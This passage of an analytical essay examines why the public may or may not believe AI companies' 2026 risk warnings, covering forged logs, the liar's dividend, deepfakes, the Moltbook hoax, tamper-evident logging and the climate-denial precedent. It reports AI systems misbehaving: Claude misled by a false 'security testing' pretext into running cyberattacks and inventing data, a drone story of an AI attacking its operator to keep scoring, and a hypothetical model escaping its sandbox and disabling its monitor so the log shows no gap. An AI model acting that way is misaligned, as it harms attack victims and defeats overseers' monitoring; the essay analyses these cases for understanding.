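Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to accepting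 such evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, backed Amodei over the weekend.

President Trump answered on Monday 14 September with six social media posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

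Trump's advisers had a more detailed version of this claim. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". The week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

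Someone who calls AI risk a "hoax" presumes that it was fabricated, and the comparison with global warming shows how they can presume this before looking at any evidence about AI. A person who believes that experts invented global warming already has an estimate of how often experts raise false alarms, and can apply it to warnings about AI.

*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News ran on 27 September, describes what the companies could gain from their warnings. It lists political influence before the November midterm elections and money from stock market listings that both companies' investors were waiting for. Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies also seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for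 years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Karpf (2026) added in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market as it prepared to list its shares.

The companies could profit from warning people. This is a reason to expect them to warn without good cause more often, but it gives little idea of how much more often.

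### Three suspicions and a reply

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has long taken AI risk seriously, answered the sceptics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He identified three stories about the companies' motives and called all of them clearly false. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

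The first explanation is that the warnings are sales hype, since a model clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough for office work. Against this, Alexander points to a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei debated strategy with other people worried about superintelligence, at a time when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in technology. Alexander also lists people who gave up money or position to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

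That is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products. It does not rule out a milder kind of hype, in which executives believe what they say but choose when and how loudly to say it with customers and investors in mind, because a transcript from 2013 can't help us judge the timing of an essay from 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies saw Coxon's post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

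The transcript also gives readers a reason to discount later warnings. Somebody who was already warning about superintelligence in 2013, when no model was remotely dangerous, might well have been warning in 2026 whatever the models were like. His long record makes him look sincere, but it also makes one more general warning less informative. Amodei's change of mind is therefore more informative. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones, and that this summer's events convinced him it had become necessary.

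The second reason is a suspicion that the warnings distract from other problems. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were talking about existential risk again while neglecting present dangers, such as military systems that already kill people. The article also listed surveillance, the environmental effects of data centers and uncontrolled hacking by AI agents as topics the companies might prefer to avoid.

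Hacking fits the theory that the warnings distract from other subjects badly, since Amodei built his case on a hacking incident. Data centers and weapons fit better, because neither is among the risks he lists at the start of his essay, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Alexander's evidence that the fear is old and sincere does not answer Shoker's point, because a sincere warning can crowd out other subjects as easily as an insincere one. But if the warnings were a distraction, they had not worked very well. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September after three weeks of warnings about rogue AI, found that 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

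The third story, regulatory capture, is in Alexander's view the most popular, and it is harder to dismiss. An industry captures regulation when the rules serve the firms they were supposed to restrain, for example because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Alexander replies that Amodei already wanted AI companies to cooperate on safety in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI and had no company of his own to protect. Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of developers that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

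The story makes it unlikely that Amodei's support for coordination began as a scheme to protect Anthropic. But regulatory capture doesn't require a scheme. A company that sincerely wants regulation will still tend to prefer rules it can meet, and it knows best which ones those are. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) contends that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that leave AI less transparent and more consolidated, which could be true even if everyone who is afraid is honest.

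The charge is hard to settle because any agreement that frontier developers would willingly sign will probably look a bit like a cartel. Amodei, for example, writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. To a critic, this is the market leader asking to freeze the race while it is ahead. But the game between Alder and Birch also supports such an arrangement, because companies are more likely to slow down if they can keep their position.

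Trump's question about bankruptcy gives a reason to believe the executives. If the rules they want would ruin their companies, asking for them is strong evidence that the executives are sincere. If the rules would protect the companies from competition, the request is weak evidence and may be self-serving. Critics cannot consistently make both charges against the same proposal, and deciding which one applies depends on what the rules would require and of whom. The embedded evaluators count in Anthropic's favour because they would see much that the company could otherwise keep private. Limits on pace are more ambiguous. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

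The people who call the warnings a plot have interests too. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump during an onstage phone call that there was too much alarm, runs Nvidia, whose chips would go unsold in a slowdown. Stocks slipped on the morning of Trump's posts for roughly that reason. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups did much to spread the "psyop" story, though it concedes that well-funded groups also promote concern about AI. A listener who heavily discounts both sides will mostly keep the beliefs she had before the dispute.

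### Sincere sources can still be wrong

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, accepts most of Alexander's case but is unmoved by it. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, written two days after Coxon resigned, Karpf (2026) said that the warnings were more than marketing and that the people giving them sincerely believed AI might end humanity. He did not think their belief was a reason for anyone else to share it. He argued that practically the entire AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up around a group of blogs on reasoning and AI.

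If he is right about the overlap, the warnings are less independent than they look. Fifty people who learned to think about AI from the same essays might all repeat one mistake, and if some gave up fortunes over it, that would only show how firmly they believed it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another inventor of deep learning, don't fit this theory well, since they built their careers in academic research long before the movement existed. Alexander's survey evidence doesn't fit it well either, because many AI researchers, mostly academics, see at least some risk of human extinction.

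Alexander's list of former employees has a different weakness, because it includes only people who left and raised the alarm. Employees who left because they were bored, or who stayed because they thought the danger was exaggerated, rarely make the news. Without knowing how many of them there are, it is hard to judge opinion inside the companies from the list.

A sincere company can also mislead without saying anything false, by publishing alarming results that suggest its models are powerful and leaving out equally alarming ones that suggest its engineers were careless. Outsiders cannot detect this from evidence of what the chief executive believed in 2013, so somebody has to examine the results that the company did not publish.

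### A claim that outsiders could not test

Anthropic had run into this problem a year earlier. Its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, described how a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against roughly thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions in each attack.

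Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report included no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that firms normally publish after an attack so that others can search their own networks. The report also did not name the victims. It had alarmed a US senator, and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta, told him that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him.

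Anthropic may have had decent reasons for withholding details. Victims often want privacy, and details can tip off attackers. Publishing the usual traces of an attack might not have settled much anyway, because the attackers relied mainly on common open-source tools. The evidence for the most striking claim, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, was in Anthropic's own logs of what people and Claude had each done. A target that found an intruder in its network could have confirmed the break-in, but not whether a person or an AI was entering the commands.

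The report also disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including login details that did not work. A company trying to hype its product would have had reason to leave this out, so its inclusion is modest evidence that the rest of the report is honest.

Still, some claims in the report deserved more belief than others. Inventing the whole campaign would have been reckless, since Anthropic said it had notified the victims and the authorities, who could have contradicted it. Inflating the estimate of how much the AI did on its own would have been much safer, because nobody else could recalculate it. That estimate was what made the episode frightening, and outsiders had almost nothing but Anthropic's word for it.

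### Whom people trust about AI

The public had little confidence in AI companies even before the disputes of 2026. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. By September 2026, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 3% trusted them a lot, according to a Quinnipiac University poll. The two surveys used different questions, so the difference between 59% and 74% does not necessarily show a decline in trust.

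In the same Quinnipiac survey, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore have distrusted the executives but shared their worry. Either people discount these warnings less than they say, or their worry has other sources. 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so people can disbelieve AI companies and still want them held to independent standards.

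Scientists are trusted more in general polls. Pew found in late 2025 that about three-quarters of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. But the question was not about AI, and it is hard to tell how much of this confidence would carry over to a field where many of the best-known scientists work, or used to work, for AI companies.

Neither political party has broad public trust on AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found in early October that most Americans disapproved of the president's handling of AI. Democrats had a small advantage on the issue, but many people trusted neither party or were unsure which to trust.

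Trust in government agencies also appears to shift with the party in power. A September survey on information in general by AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 44% of adults placed at least moderate trust in what federal agencies tell them. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, that share rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. A federal office that reported on AI danger could therefore lose much of one party's trust and gain the other's after an election, even if its staff and methods stayed the same.

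## What happens when recordings and logs could be forged

If people don't trust a company's word, it can show them evidence, such as a log of what its model did, but someone could have forged the log.

### How forgery weakens true records

A listener can use Bayes' rule to judge a log that might be forged, just as they can with a warning. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model escaped its test environment last week. An escape would leave a log 80% of the time. Without an escape, there is a 1% chance that someone would forge a log of one. Out of 1,000 such weeks, the 100 with an escape produce 80 real logs, and the other 900 produce 9 forged ones. So 80 of the 89 logs are real, and seeing a log should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 90%.

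Now suppose forged logs turn up in 20% of the weeks without an escape. Of the 260 logs, 180 are then forged and only 80 are true, so the listener's estimate should rise only to about 31%. Each true log is now much weaker evidence, even though it hasn't been altered.

The listener has to rely on her own estimate of how common forgery is, so a campaign to convince her that fakes are everywhere can do as much damage as the fakes. That estimate should also depend on who could have made the log. Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chat in a minute, but forging matching records at two organisations that have no reason to protect each other is much harder. Even at the 20% forgery rate, two independent logs would raise her confidence in what they record to 64%.

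Image generators make it easier to fake agreement between photographs. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of Google's generators can keep five characters consistent from picture to picture. Several fake photographs of one event can then seem to confirm each other, although they all have the same source.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*, pointing out that some of the most dangerous lies are denials. A genuine recording becomes easier to dismiss as people learn what fakes can do, so the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger. In the calculation above, the liar only has to move the listener's estimate of the chance of forgery from 1% towards 20%, which he can do without forging anything.

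Such a denial can be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on international criminal trials, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by claiming that someone cloned the audio. The claim may help him procedurally.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested false denials on 15,287 American adults in five survey experiments between 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about a politician, no longer in office, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, invented for the study, in which the politician called the story fake. In one version, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is real, and in another, the politician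 blamed opponents.

Two of these experiments compared text with video. The table shows how much more support the politician gained than by staying silent, in standard deviations. The researchers describe 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| How participants learned of the scandal | Denial stressing uncertainty | Denial blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
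| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant gain | 0.14 |

In the February 2021 experiment, 44% of participants who read about a politician's scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a denial, 32 to 34% said this.

Most evidence about AI incidents is text, such as logs, transcripts and reports, and the denials were effective against text. The comparison is loose, because participants read a short account of a scandal, whereas a log contains technical details that an expert could check. But most of the public will also read only a short account of an AI incident.

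It is less clear that the dividend depends on new technology. In a separate experiment, a claim of misinformation did slightly better than a plain denial, by 0.06 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schiff and colleagues accept that liars may have done about as well in the past. It is also unclear how much the denials changed what people believed. In the experiment with the clearest question, denials cut the share who believed the politician had made the remark from 44% to about 35%, but results from the other experiments were mixed.

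Video may have become easier to deny since then. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2024 in which 182 people in Germany, mostly students, watched genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. They then read a statement in which the politician either falsely called the video a deepfake or apologised. Participants rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale after the false claim, and at 3.0 each after the apology.

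That is a large gap, but an apology concedes the accusation, so the experiment doesn't show that lying works better than silence. Only about a sixth of the gap came from people believing that the video was fake. Participants also rated the video from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. More worryingly, those who had read an apology from one of the politicians, and so had no denial to make them suspicious, still gave his genuine video an average of 4.1.

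### How well people and software spot fakes

People are not good at recognising synthetic media by eye. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which participants did little better than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones, and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in three studies that both ordinary video distortions and the flaws left by deepfake software can make a video less credible. Viewers who rely on flaws may therefore accept a fake that has none or reject a genuine video shot on a cheap phone.

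Training could make people better at spotting fake images, but it could also make them suspicious of real ones. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested each intervention on both real and fake images, because someone who learned to call every image fake would get a perfect score on the fakes.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested open-source deepfake detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors scored 45 to 50% worse than on earlier test sets. Some generators now add an invisible watermark to each image, but only compatible detectors can read it. People can also run open-weight generators on their own computers, where the provider can't enforce its safeguards.

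A fake may still influence people who recognise it as fake. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that deepfakes influenced even participants who believed a warning that the video was fake, though the way the task was framed could also explain this result. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, a deepfake gave participants a false belief about a politician even though they found the video hard to believe.

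These studies are about faces and voices. A log has no lighting or lip movements to examine, so the only way to test it is to compare it with other records.

### Two AI incidents that were not what they seemed

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone. The drone scored points for destroying missile sites, but its human operator sometimes told it not to attack. Hamilton said that it killed the operator and, after it was trained not to, destroyed the communications tower that relayed the operator's orders.

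The society published his account in a summary of the conference, and within days it made headlines around the world. The Air Force then denied running any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

The story spread without any forged evidence. An official with a relevant job title had told it at a respectable event, and people repeated it before anyone had seen a log. The society added the correction to its summary and several news outlets changed their headlines, but people who had already shared the story had little reason to check it again. The correction removed only one supposed example of a system pursuing its score in a way its designers didn't want, and researchers have documented real examples in other settings.

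The second case involved actual deception. Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents seemed to be founding a religion, writing manifestos against humanity and planning a secret language. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Elon Musk saw in it the "very early stages of the singularity" and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was also impressed.

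Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. According to his findings, quoted by 9to5Mac, two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. His debunking is more credible because his employer has warned about superintelligence for years and might have gained from the scare. The security firm Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned the more than 1.6 million registered agents, and that a flaw let outsiders post as any agent.

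*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much of the activity on Moltbook was autonomous. The software behind the agents wakes them every few hours, so an agent that nobody is steering should post at fairly regular intervals. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% posted regularly, 55% posted irregularly and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral themes it traced began with a clearly regular account.

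Those percentages are not very reliable. An agent can also post irregularly because its owner's computer keeps going offline, and *AI or human?* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the study put the shares at 27% and 37%. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, but the paper is inconsistent about whether human-operated or autonomous agents returned first. The case against the most famous screenshots doesn't depend on these percentages, because Stewart traced the screenshots directly.

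Some of what happened on Moltbook was real. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examined a message that asked agents to keep reposting it. Seven accounts, probably all run by one person, posted most of the copies on a regular schedule. A few other agents obeyed the message, but they stopped when those seven accounts stopped. Confessions are hard to check too. Peter Girnus, a product manager, said on X that he had written one of the most viral manifestos while pretending to be an agent, but his post was also unverified.

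The corrections reached prominent people fairly quickly. Within about a week Karpathy was calling the site a "dumpster fire", and other users had attached a note disputing one viral post. It is unclear how many people who saw the screenshots also saw any of these corrections.

An older false story may have helped to produce the new one. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how newspapers falsely reported in 2017 that Facebook had shut down chatbots for inventing their own language. The researchers had only changed the settings, because they wanted chatbots that could negotiate with people. One of those researchers, Dhruv Batra, thinks that today's models trained on the news coverage. If so, agents asking for a secret language in 2026 may have been imitating that story.

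Debunking can also reduce trust in companies that had no part in the hoax. Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026) quotes a commentator who responded to the affair by warning that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate how close they are to human-level AI because the exaggeration is free marketing. Neither company ran Moltbook, but a reader who counts it among "AI companies' scare stories" will conclude that such stories are false more often than she had thought, and will be more doubtful of the next log that one of those companies publishes.

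### How signed records and tamper-evident logs work

A provenance record is meant to make forgery harder. C2PA, a widely used provenance standard for images and video, works roughly as follows.

1. The camera or editing program puts the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.
2. The program attaches a statement that includes the hash and details such as which device made the file and what edits followed.
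3. It signs the statement with a secret key. Only someone who has that key can make the signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If either check fails, someone has changed the file or the statement since the signing.

A valid signature proves that whoever held the key signed this exact file. As Wu and colleagues stress, it doesn't prove that the event in the picture took place. Someone could sign a photograph of a scene staged with actors. Taking a screenshot or uploading the file to some platforms removes the signed record. Many genuine files will therefore have no record, so a missing one proves little.

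Logs need more than a signature, because a developer could delete the embarrassing parts before signing. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters or deletes an entry, the next one no longer matches. The developer could still rewrite everything from that point on, so it also sends the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, say every hour. The hash doesn't reveal the contents of the log, but any later change to the entries it covers would produce a different hash. If there are several outsiders, they need to compare hashes, or the developer could show them different logs.

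This works well against a cover-up that begins after an incident, because the developer has to commit to each hour's entries before it knows which ones will matter. It does little to reveal events that were never logged. In the invented case of the model that switched off its monitor for eleven minutes, the monitor wrote no entries during that time, so every hash would match even though the incident was missing from the log. Requiring the monitor to write an entry every minute would expose the gap, but not what the model did during it.

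The hashes also can't show that an entry was true when a person or an AI agent wrote it. Engineers who wanted a frightening story could tell a model to misbehave, then record accurately what it did but leave their instructions out of the log. If hourly hashes cut the chance of a forged log from 20% to 1%, a listener worried about later tampering could raise her belief from 31% to 90%, but a listener who suspected that the company had staged the whole thing would have no reason to change her mind.

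### Does distrust matter more than forgery?

Perhaps people reject true evidence because it comes from a side they oppose, and forgery has little to do with it. Deepfakes would then at most give them a new excuse. Trump, for example, called AI risk a hoax without alleging that anyone had faked a log.

Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, offers some support from the war in Sudan. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a fake recording of Sudan's army chief discussing an attack on civilians. Of 106 of the most-liked comments, 82% expressed distrust. But only 10% of the reasons in those comments had to do with AI, while 37% concerned the presenter's reputation or motives. Some commenters accepted the recording as genuine and defended what the general seemed to be ordering. They were largely right to distrust the post, but few of them had detected the fake. (The most-liked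 comments on X are not a sample of Sudanese opinion, and the researcher had to infer people's reasons from a line or two of text.)

In Mohamed's other case, by contrast, most commenters rejected a false claim of forgery. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was made with AI. The recording was authentic, and 91% of 105 comments expressed distrust of his claim. The most common reason was that commenters thought AI could not produce the overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Ardol got almost no liar's dividend partly because people believed that such a forgery was impossible, and that argument gets weaker as voice generators improve.

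Party loyalty doesn't explain the American results very well either. When politicians blamed their opponents for a fake story, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations among voters of their own party and by 0.17 among voters of the other party.

Forging a log takes someone who is both willing and able, so better tools for faking evidence do the most damage where trust is already low, as it is for AI companies. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the escape happened, and then sees a log of it. If she thinks there is only a 2% chance that the developer would want to forge a log, this one should raise her belief to 82%, even if forgery is effortless. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it would want to, effortless forgery would leave her belief at 15%.

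Signed records ought to help most when people think a company is willing to forge its records, because they make forgery harder. But few people will ever check a hash themselves. They will rely on whichever outsider received the hashes from the company, and if they distrust that outsider as much as they distrust the company, signed records will not reassure them.

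## What the climate and ozone disputes show

Evidence about the atmosphere has always been more open than evidence about AI, because scientists outside the companies involved could take their own measurements, and governments set up panels to assess the results. States agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone but for decades failed to agree on comparable cuts in greenhouse gases. The two disputes are therefore a reasonable test of what a trusted channel for information can achieve.

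### How organised doubt worked

Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming well. Supran (2024) wrote in *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, that 63 to 83% of the projections they reported between 1977 and 2003 matched later observations, depending on the measure. Yet in 2000 ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science", which claimed that scientists could not attribute the recent warming to people.

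Supran is a long-standing critic of Exxon, which has accused him of manufacturing science for a political campaign. But he also found that academic and government models made forecasts similar to Exxon's. The evidence was therefore available outside the company, and the industry aimed to keep it in dispute.

In 1998, opponents of the Kyoto climate treaty planned to shift the debate from values, where they were losing, to facts. The draft plan, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998), was circulated in April on behalf of a group that included the American Petroleum Institute, Exxon, Chevron and several think tanks. Governments had agreed to the treaty, which limited greenhouse gases, four months earlier. Opponents had mostly argued that it would cost too much, and the group thought this made the United States look selfish. If the group could show that the science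 did not support the treaty, American negotiators would no longer have to make concessions to avoid looking selfish.

The group would count it as a victory when ordinary citizens and the media recognised "uncertainties in climate science". They planned to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, brief science writers in the 20 largest media markets, and spend $5 million on a data centre as an alternative to the UN's climate panel. They needed some scientists willing to express doubt, but no rival theory. They had a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans" in which 58% became more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted the human cause of climate change.

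The plan was a draft, and it does not show how much of it anyone carried out. Some of the people who drafted it may have believed what they wrote, since they claimed that most "true climate scientists" agreed with them.

Supran testified that between 1992 and 2017 ExxonMobil gave $39 million to 73 organisations that denied climate science. Brulle, in *Institutionalizing delay*, put the combined income of 91 organisations in the climate denial movement at just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010, but many of them also worked on other subjects, so this figure doesn't measure spending on climate. He could trace only $64 million a year to foundations. According to the Climate Social Science Network's *Obstructing action* (2021), 74% of contributions to such groups between 2003 and 2018 came from unidentified sources. People who don't know who funds a group cannot work out how much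 to discount its claims.

Much of the argument relied on a demand for certainty. Walker's group objected that nobody knew "for sure" whether the climate was changing or whether people influenced it. Research on a system as complex as the climate can rarely meet that standard. The demand was also one-sided, because the group did not ask for proof that emissions were harmless before companies continued producing them.

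Opponents also attacked individual scientists. Ben Santer led the writing of the chapter behind the UN panel's 1995 finding of a "discernible human influence" on climate. In 1996 the Global Climate Coalition, whose members included Exxon, Shell and BP, circulated a briefing on "scientific cleansing" that accused him of manipulating the panel's review process. Santer had edited the chapter after governments approved the report's summary, because the panel's rules required the chapter and summary to agree. But an outsider could think politicians had rewritten the science.

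### How much the doubt mattered

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that the same few physicists had worked on many of these campaigns. Fred Seitz, Fred Singer, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow, who had built their careers in Cold War science, later disputed research on subjects such as tobacco smoke, acid rain, ozone and climate, mostly far from their own fields. Journalists who wanted to be balanced gave them equal time with specialists. Oreskes and Conway think the physicists' main motive was a belief in free markets. They note that Nierenberg played down global warming in a 1983 report, six years before the first coordinated corporate campaign they could identify.

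Hamblin, Weart and colleagues (2011), in *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt*, largely accepted this history but had reservations about the explanation. Neil Maher found the evidence about motive thin, and still wanted to know how the men succeeded for so long and why these disputes took place mainly in the United States. Mark Carey pointed out that the book examined the political pressures on the doubters but hardly any of those on the scientists they attacked. Nierenberg's son and two co-authors have disputed the account of the 1983 report, arguing that Nierenberg shared the views of the other scientists who wrote it.

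The most serious objection is that Oreskes and Conway treat the long delays between settled science and government action as evidence that spreading doubt worked, when governments delay for many reasons. In a review summarised in Hulme's *My 2010 'Climate Book of the Year'*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann objected that policy never follows cleanly from scientific evidence, with or without contrarians.

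A US Senate vote in July 1997 supports Grundmann. Senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new emissions limits or would seriously harm the American economy. These objections were about fairness and cost, and they could have led the Senate to reject the Kyoto treaty even if every senator had accepted the science. Oreskes and Conway could reply that industry had been campaigning for eight years by then, and that more worried senators might have accepted a higher cost. Doubt about the science probably contributed to the delay, but it is hard to attribute most of the delay to it.

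Hulme adds that campaigners made the problem worse by presenting climate policy as a necessary consequence of the science. If a policy seems to follow directly from a scientific finding, its opponents have a strong reason to attack the finding. An AI agreement that depended entirely on one capability test would give its opponents a similar reason to attack the test.

### How the climate panel agrees on a text

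Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It produces reports that governments endorse, drawing on thousands of published papers rather than doing its own research.

1. Governments agree on an outline and nominate authors. The panel's bureaux, committees of scientists whom governments elect, choose among the nominees.
2. The authors write a draft and outside experts comment on it. Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, this stage normally lasts eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a revised draft, and review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. The 234 authors of the 2021 report on the physical science received more than 78,000.
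3. A smaller group of authors drafts a Summary for Policymakers, on which governments comment in writing.
4. Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until they agree on it. The authors judge whether each proposed change is consistent with the full report.
5. Governments accept the full report as a whole. As the IPCC (2024) explains, acceptance means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced, and does not involve discussing every line.

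IPCC authors describe uncertainty with fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. An author can therefore have high confidence that something is only 66% likely. The terms help keep chapters consistent, but they work less well for the public. In experiments, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers tend to interpret the terms as closer to even odds than the IPCC intends.

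### What approval buys and what it costs

A government that has agreed to every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as another country's propaganda. This matters because a few countries do much of the writing. Hughes found in *The Politics of Approval* that 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the two most recent rounds of reports. At the approval meeting, the other governments can challenge the text.

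Governments press for changes to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Hughes recounts that in 1990 the American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, while the Soviet one wanted caveats and a mention of possible benefits to agriculture. The meeting ended at four in the morning with delegates on the podium shouting at each other. But many governments don't take part. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) counted representatives of only 89 of the panel's 195 member countries at its October 2025 meeting in Lima.

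All this takes time. Eight years passed between the panel's 2013 report on the physical science and the next one. A gap that long would matter far more for AI, where models change within months.

Approval also affects the content. Hughes notes that the authors' presence limits what governments can change, but that governments still sometimes delete sentences or make them vaguer. In 2014 governments removed figures that grouped countries by income from the summary on cutting emissions, though the figures stayed in the full report.

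The reports have also tended to understate some kinds of change. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed past assessments and concluded that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They attributed this partly to scientific norms of restraint, and thought that fear of being called alarmist might add to it. If they are right, scientists introduce much of the caution before any government sees the text, and attacks like the one on Santer could make the next report more cautious.

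Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues calculated in 2012, for example, that sea level had been rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the panel's central projection of 2 millimetres. But they also found that temperatures had risen about as fast as the panel projected. The panel has also overstated dangers, as when its 2007 report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Its caution therefore varies with the subject, so readers cannot correct for it by assuming that everything is worse than the panel reports.

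### Telling people that scientists agree

About 97% of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate, but much of the public thinks the figure is lower. Campaigners have hoped that correcting this mistake would increase support for action.

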